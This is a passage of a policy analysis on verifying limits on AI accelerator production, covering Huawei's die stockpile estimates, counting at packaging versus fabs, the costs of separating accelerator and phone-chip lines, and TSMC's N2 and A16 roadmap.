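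The number of TSMC-made dies Huawei has left depends on which estimate of its original stock is right. Patel and colleagues attribute 1.3 million accelerators to Huawei in 2024 and 2025. Roughly half were two-die 910Cs, so the total would need about 2 million dies, ignoring packaging losses. If all of those dies came from TSMC, an original stock of 2.9 million would have left Huawei with about 900,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware, citing CSIS, put the original stock at only slightly more than 2 million, which would have left almost none.

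Epoch AI expects Huawei to build another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and use up its stockpile. Those chips would need 860,000 dies, which is close to the higher estimate. But Epoch AI based its forecast on the memory available to Huawei, so it is only weak evidence about the number of dies.

SMIC's output makes Huawei's total stock of dies even less certain. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei lacked the memory to package them all, so on those figures its total stock grew by about a million dies that year. But if SMIC made few or no Ascend dies, as McGuire thinks possible, the stock shrank by about 1.5 million. Counting packaged accelerators would give the same number in both cases.

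Satellites would be unlikely to find such a stock. Even Sophgo's entire order of roughly 50,000 wafers would fill only 2,000 boxes of 25, which would fit in two or three large shipping containers.

A country could also package a stock of dies quickly if it had the packaging plants and the memory. A million accelerators the size of Blackwell would need about 71,000 CoWoS wafers, less than one month of TSMC's capacity in 2026. Each package would take several weeks to finish, but the months of fab work would already be done.

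### Could packaging replace the fab as the counting point?

Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring is practical partly because fewer than 20 fabs can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production, die fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. An agreement could instead not monitor fabs and count accelerators only when their dies enter packaging.

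This would make separation much easier. If accelerators used 87% of CoWoS capacity, total capacity would overstate their use by only 15%, whereas N3's total output in 2026 is about twice its accelerator output, or more. Inspectors could count packages directly, without estimating die yield. Most phone and PC chips would be outside the system, so Apple and Qualcomm would have little reason to fear that inspectors would reveal their orders.

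Counting at packaging would give inspectors less warning of new accelerators than counting wafer starts. A wafer spends about 15 weeks on the line, and Epoch AI assumes that another 10 weeks pass between its completion and the sale of the accelerator, so inspectors who counted wafer starts would have around 25 weeks' notice. Packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, so inspectors who counted at that stage would have about eight weeks' notice and would not know about dies in storage.

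A secret packaging plant is also more plausible than a secret leading-edge fab. Making interposers doesn't require EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries, which doesn't make leading-edge chips, has agreed to supply interposers to TSMC. The packaging also doesn't have to be excellent. Notebookcheck describes Huawei's 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to heat problems, but Huawei has sold hundreds of thousands of them.

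So packaging is a good place to check the fab's accelerator count, but a poor replacement for it. The fab should keep counting accelerator wafers at the start, and the parties should then account for every working die until it enters a declared packaging plant or someone destroys it:

working dies from the fab = dies entering packaging + dies destroyed + increase in stored dies

The 10,000 Blackwell wafers might yield 455,000 working dies. If 5,000 of those broke during sawing and went to the crusher, and the packaging plants received 400,000 and destroyed none, the remaining 50,000 should be in storage, where inspectors could count and seal them. At two dies each, they would be enough for 25,000 Blackwells.

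A fab count that began in 2026 would not include dies made earlier, so each party would have to declare its existing stock as an opening balance when it joined. Huawei could misstate its stock by hundreds of thousands of dies and still be consistent with the published estimates.

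## Giving accelerators their own lines or process variants

An agreement could also require fabs to produce accelerators separately from other chips, which might make the accelerators easier to count. The table compares four ways of separating production. The comparison is an inference from how fabs work, since published proposals rarely discuss these options.

| Separation | What inspectors gain | What the fab loses | How soon the fab could undo it |
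|---|---|---|---|
| In the records only | A class for each lot, which they can test | Staff time and some sampled wafers | With the next lot |
| In time | Periods when no accelerator should enter the line | Freedom to start wafers when customers need them | Within minutes, by loading another mask |
| In space | Buildings where any accelerator mask or wafer is a violation | The ability to even out demand across buildings | Within days, if the other buildings run the same process variant |
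| By process variant | A difference in the recipe and sometimes in the finished wafer | Customers' freedom to choose a process | A year or more for a new design, much less if one is ready |

Making accelerators and phone chips at different times on the same line works poorly, because wafers stay on the line for three to four months and keep returning to the same machines. If a fab started accelerators in the first half of each month and phone chips in the second, about seven alternating groups of wafers would be on the line at once. To keep the two types fully apart, the fab would have to empty the line before each switch. If it started wafers for six months and then took three and a half months to empty the line, it would lose more than a third of its output.

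To lower inspection costs, a rule could cover only the first patterned layer. Inspectors would watch the scanners that print this layer during periods reserved for phone chips, when a single grid of large dies would reveal a violation. They could still miss an accelerator die with the same size and shape as a phone chip.

TSMC builds its large fabs in phases, each with its own cleanroom, so one phase could be reserved for accelerators. Counting all the wafers from that phase would then give its accelerator wafer count. In a phase reserved for phone and PC chips, an accelerator mask would be a violation whatever the lot records showed. In a mixed fab, the same mask has a legitimate use, so inspectors have to work out which wafers it printed.

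But neighbouring buildings often work together. Wu, Chen and Shih's *Route planning for two wafer fabs with capacity-sharing mechanisms* describes companies that build two fabs side by side so that one product can pass through both. An agreement would have to forbid such routes or require fabs to record every wafer that crosses between buildings.

If both buildings run the same variant, the fab could also end the separation by moving a mask set from one to the other. An example from Intel doesn't show how quickly a fab could make larger changes. eWeek reported in the mid-2000s that Intel's "flex fabs" in Ireland used a common set of tools to make chips on two generations of process, but it got no figure for how quickly the lines could switch.

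### What it costs to split a shared line

A shared line needs enough machines for the month when the two classes together need the most wafers. Separate lines need enough for the busiest month of each class. If aₜ and bₜ are the wafers that phone chips and accelerators need in month t, then

max(aₜ + bₜ) ≤ max(aₜ) + max(bₜ)

The two sides are equal only if both classes peak in the same month. In the invented example below, phone makers order most from April to June, ahead of autumn launches, and accelerator makers order most from October to December.

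| Months | Phone wafers started per month | Accelerator wafers started per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 30,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| April to June | 55,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| July to September | 45,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| October to December | 30,000 | 65,000 | 95,000 |

A shared line with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month could meet all of this demand and would be 95% full on average. Separate lines would need capacities of 55,000 and 65,000, or 120,000 in total, and would be 79% full.

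If the fab couldn't buy more machines, it would have to divide its capacity of 100,000 wafers a month between the two lines. If it gave 45,000 to phone chips and 55,000 to accelerators, it would be short of accelerator capacity by 5,000 wafers a month from January to March and 10,000 from October to December, and short of phone capacity by 10,000 a month from April to June. During each shortage, machines on the other line would stand idle. The fab would lose 75,000 wafers a year, or 6.6% of its output, worth $1.5 billion at $20,000 each. No other split would lose less, though customers could reduce the loss by ordering early and storing chips.

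Unpredictable demand adds to the cost of separate lines. Suppose demand for each class of chip varies independently, with a standard deviation of 5,000 wafers a month, and the fab keeps spare capacity equal to two standard deviations of the demand on each line. Two separate lines would need 20,000 wafers a month of spare capacity. A shared line would need about 14,000, because a rise in demand for one class sometimes coincides with a fall in demand for the other.

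Separation can also waste capacity when demand is steady, because different products use the machines in different proportions. In *Optimal Allocation of Product Loadings Across Multiple Facilities*, Muir (1997) worked with Intel to look for ways that fabs with the same process could start more wafers, without buying equipment, by dividing products among themselves differently. Muir's thesis, *Semiconductor fabrication capacity gains through optimal allocation of product loadings* (1997), also covered sharing equipment across process technologies.

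Suppose two fabs each have enough scanner and etching time for 100,000 average wafers a month. Phone wafers need 10% more scanner time than average and 10% less etching time, and accelerator wafers need the opposite. Each fab can finish 100,000 wafers a month if it makes equal numbers of both, but only about 91,000 if it makes just one product, because one kind of machine runs out of time first. The company could recover the loss by moving machines between the fabs until each suited its product, but that would also make the separation harder to reverse.

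In 2026 a dedicated accelerator line would probably stay full, because customers want more accelerators than TSMC can make. Most of the idle time would be on the phone line, where spare machines couldn't be used to fill accelerator orders. TSMC would resist separate lines because it depends on moving work around. In July 2026, TSMC told investors that better use of capacity across nodes would support its profits, and described "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes."

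TSMC has dedicated capacity to one customer before. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, it committed $10 billion in 2013 to build 20-nanometer capacity for Apple. TSMC then had to share orders for Apple's next generation of chips with Samsung, which got more than 60% of them in 2015. A fab can recover from a loss like that by using the machines to make chips for other customers. A separation rule would limit which customers' chips those machines could make.

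### Phone chips are moving to N2

The market is already partly separating the two classes, as phone chips move to N2 and accelerators fill N3. Chiam and colleagues attribute the move partly to phone makers' existing plans and partly to the N3 shortage. They expect companies that can't get enough N3 wafers to keep selling older chips longer or go straight to N2. These companies would then pay for the separation themselves, without any agreement.

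However, N3 is unlikely to become a pure accelerator process. The forecast 86% AI-related share in 2027 includes server processors and switches, and leaves 14% for other chips. TSMC (2026) also expects more than ten products on N3A, a version of N3 for cars that enters production in 2026.

Phone chips and accelerators will share a process again on N2. AMD already uses it for the MI400's compute dies. Kundojjala and colleagues write that most accelerators are still one generation behind the newest process, which suggests that others will move to N2 too. They forecast that Apple, which took over half of each new node for more than a decade, will take 48% of N2, including A16. 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點* reports that TSMC expects its N2-family capacity to more than double in 2027, with demand from smartphones, high-performance computing and AI.

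The move to N2 also changes where a country could quickly find extra accelerator capacity. N3 lines will have fewer phone wafers to replace with accelerator wafers, while N2 lines will have more and can make faster, more efficient accelerators. Inspectors who concentrated on N3 because most accelerators were made there could miss a switch from phone chips to accelerators on N2.

### A16 and backside power

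TSMC appears to plan a more lasting division after N2. In *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, Hutcheson (2026) of TechInsights writes that the company's April 2026 roadmap splits the industry's roadmap for the first time since 1992. He explains that mobile chips are limited by cost and power, while AI chips are limited by performance and heat. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) describes one series of processes for phones and PCs, updated every year, and another for AI and high-performance computing, updated every two years. The AI series consists of A16 and its successor, A12.

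The main difference is where the power wiring goes. In an ordinary chip, power and signals share the wiring layers above the transistors. The power wires lose voltage equal to the current times their resistance. Suppose an 800 mm² accelerator die uses 500 watts at 0.8 volts. It draws 625 amps, and with a resistance of 0.1 milliohms it would lose 62 millivolts, or 8% of its supply. A 100 mm² phone die that uses 5 watts draws only about 6 amps. Even if its smaller area gave it eight times the resistance, it would lose just 5 millivolts.

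Backside power delivery moves a chip's power wiring to the back of the silicon. The fab first builds the transistors and signal wiring, then typically bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer that supports it. It thins the original wafer from behind and adds the power wiring there. In TSMC's version, called Super Power Rail, contacts from the back reach the transistors directly, according to EDACafe (2024). This leaves more room for signal wiring on the front, but the very thin silicon can develop hot spots, and the extra steps make each wafer more expensive. Accelerators stand to gain much more from this than phone chips do.

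Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P, an improved version of N2, with this power delivery added. It makes a chip 8 to 10% faster at the same power, or cuts power use by 15 to 20% at the same speed. *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) relays a Taiwanese report that A16 will enter volume production in the last quarter of 2026, while a TSMC executive quoted by Tom's Hardware expected 2027, depending on customers.

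Nvidia is likely to be an early A16 customer. 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026) predicts that Nvidia's Feynman accelerators, due in the second half of 2028, will use the process. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that only AI companies currently want A16, and repeats a rumour that Apple will skip it.

Power wiring on the back of a wafer would be strong evidence to an inspector that the wafer did not carry phone chips, though it could still carry server processors. An A16 line would also leave useful records outside the scanner logs. The machines that bond and thin wafers would limit its output, and purchases of support wafers would give a rough count of its finished wafers. But the metal on the back would make infrared inspection harder by blocking the view of the die's main blocks.

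Power wiring on the front of a wafer would reveal much less about which chips it holds. 聯合新聞網 reports that Wei said some accelerators may use backside power and iPhones do not. The other accelerators will have their power wiring on the front, as phone chips do, so an inspector who treated every wafer without backside power as a phone or PC wafer would miss them.

### How cleanly the roadmap divides

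TSMC's own descriptions of its processes show more overlap than the two series suggest. The table combines them with analysts' expectations.

| Process | Planned production | Power wiring | Expected uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 and N2P | 2025 and 2026 | Front | Phones, PCs and some AI chips |
| A16 | Late 2026 or 2027 | Back | AI and high-performance computing |
| N2U | 2028 | Front | AI, high-performance computing and phones |
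| A14 | 2028 | Front | AI, high-performance computing and phones |
| A13 | 2029 | Front | AI, high-performance computing and phones |
| A12 | 2029 | Back | AI and high-performance computing |

The sources disagree most clearly about A13. Tom's Hardware places it in the series for phones and PCs, but TrendForce relays a report that it will be a core option for AI accelerators and high-end processors. Kundojjala and colleagues expect TSMC to design A14 for both markets from the start and Apple to take 67% of it. On this evidence, TSMC's roadmap has two processes reserved for AI and high-performance computing, and accelerators can also use all the others.

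The variants also differ in how hard it is to move a design from one to another. IT之家 reports that N2U can accept N2P designs without a large redesign, so a rule that put phone chips on one and accelerators on the other would hardly separate them. Moving to A16 takes more work, and a TSMC speaker in Shilov's *TSMC 1.6nm update* says it needs "additional design effort." A customer moving an A16 accelerator onto a phone line would have to redo much of the layout, which could take a year or more. It could avoid that delay by preparing a second design in advance.

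Separate process variants can share a building. In *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to make A16 and the N2 variants largely in the same phases of the same fabs. According to 황, A16 changes the front-side structures as little as possible, and EDACafe reports that TSMC will use its existing EUV machines for it. Phone wafers and A16 wafers could therefore share most of the line until the backside steps begin.

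Customers can also ignore a specialized variant. TSMC developed N2X for chips that run at very high speeds, but Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reported that it barely featured at a TSMC event in Munich in November 2026. It is unclear whether any product will use it. A16 has better prospects because Nvidia appears to want it, but an agreement that relied on A16 to separate accelerators from phone and PC chips would depend on Nvidia's product plans.

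### Should an agreement require separation?

A rule requiring separate buildings would make violations easier to recognize. In a mixed fab, a cheater can use an accelerator mask that is already there for legitimate production. With separate buildings, someone would have to bring that mask into the phone building, where inspectors could find it by checking the mask store, without testing any wafers. They could check a few hundred mask sets much more often than tens of thousands of lots.

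This is also a relatively easy time to introduce such a rule, because many fabs are still being built. TSMC said in July 2026 that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, and would probably add four or more in Arizona. Accelerators may fill some of these fabs even if no agreement requires it. Dedicating a new fab from the start would disrupt much less production than dividing a working one.

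But inspectors would still have to do the hardest part of their work, which is finding accelerators among wafers declared as phone or PC chips. Those wafers would still be in the other buildings, and inspectors would have to sample just as many of them, so Apple and Qualcomm would face the same intrusion as before. Separation might even cause inspectors to miss more accelerators if it led them to relax their checks on the phone lines.

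Dedicated buildings would cause another problem if the parties later reduced the number of accelerators they allowed. A dedicated building would have to stand partly idle or change its purpose, whereas a mixed fab could switch some of its machines to phone chips. An idle accelerator building, with approved machines and the right masks nearby, would be especially useful to a government that wanted to break the agreement quickly.

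The burden would also differ between countries. TSMC has enough volume to fill several buildings with each class of chip. SMIC's advanced output is much smaller, and splitting it would leave two small lines, each needing its own spare machines. If one line needed 2.5 machines' worth of capacity for some step, SMIC would have to buy three machines, but if that work were split evenly between two lines, it would have to buy four. China might reasonably see a uniform separation rule as more costly for SMIC than for TSMC.

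For existing N3 fabs, these objections seem to outweigh the case for separation. The fab would lose flexibility, and inspectors would still have to examine wafers in the phone buildings. The case is closer for new buildings, where an agreement could make separation voluntary. If a fab declared a building accelerator-only, inspectors could count every wafer from it as an accelerator wafer and skip the product-class tests. They would still have to check that no wafers left uncounted. The fab would have little reason to send phone chips through that building, because they would count against its accelerator allowance.
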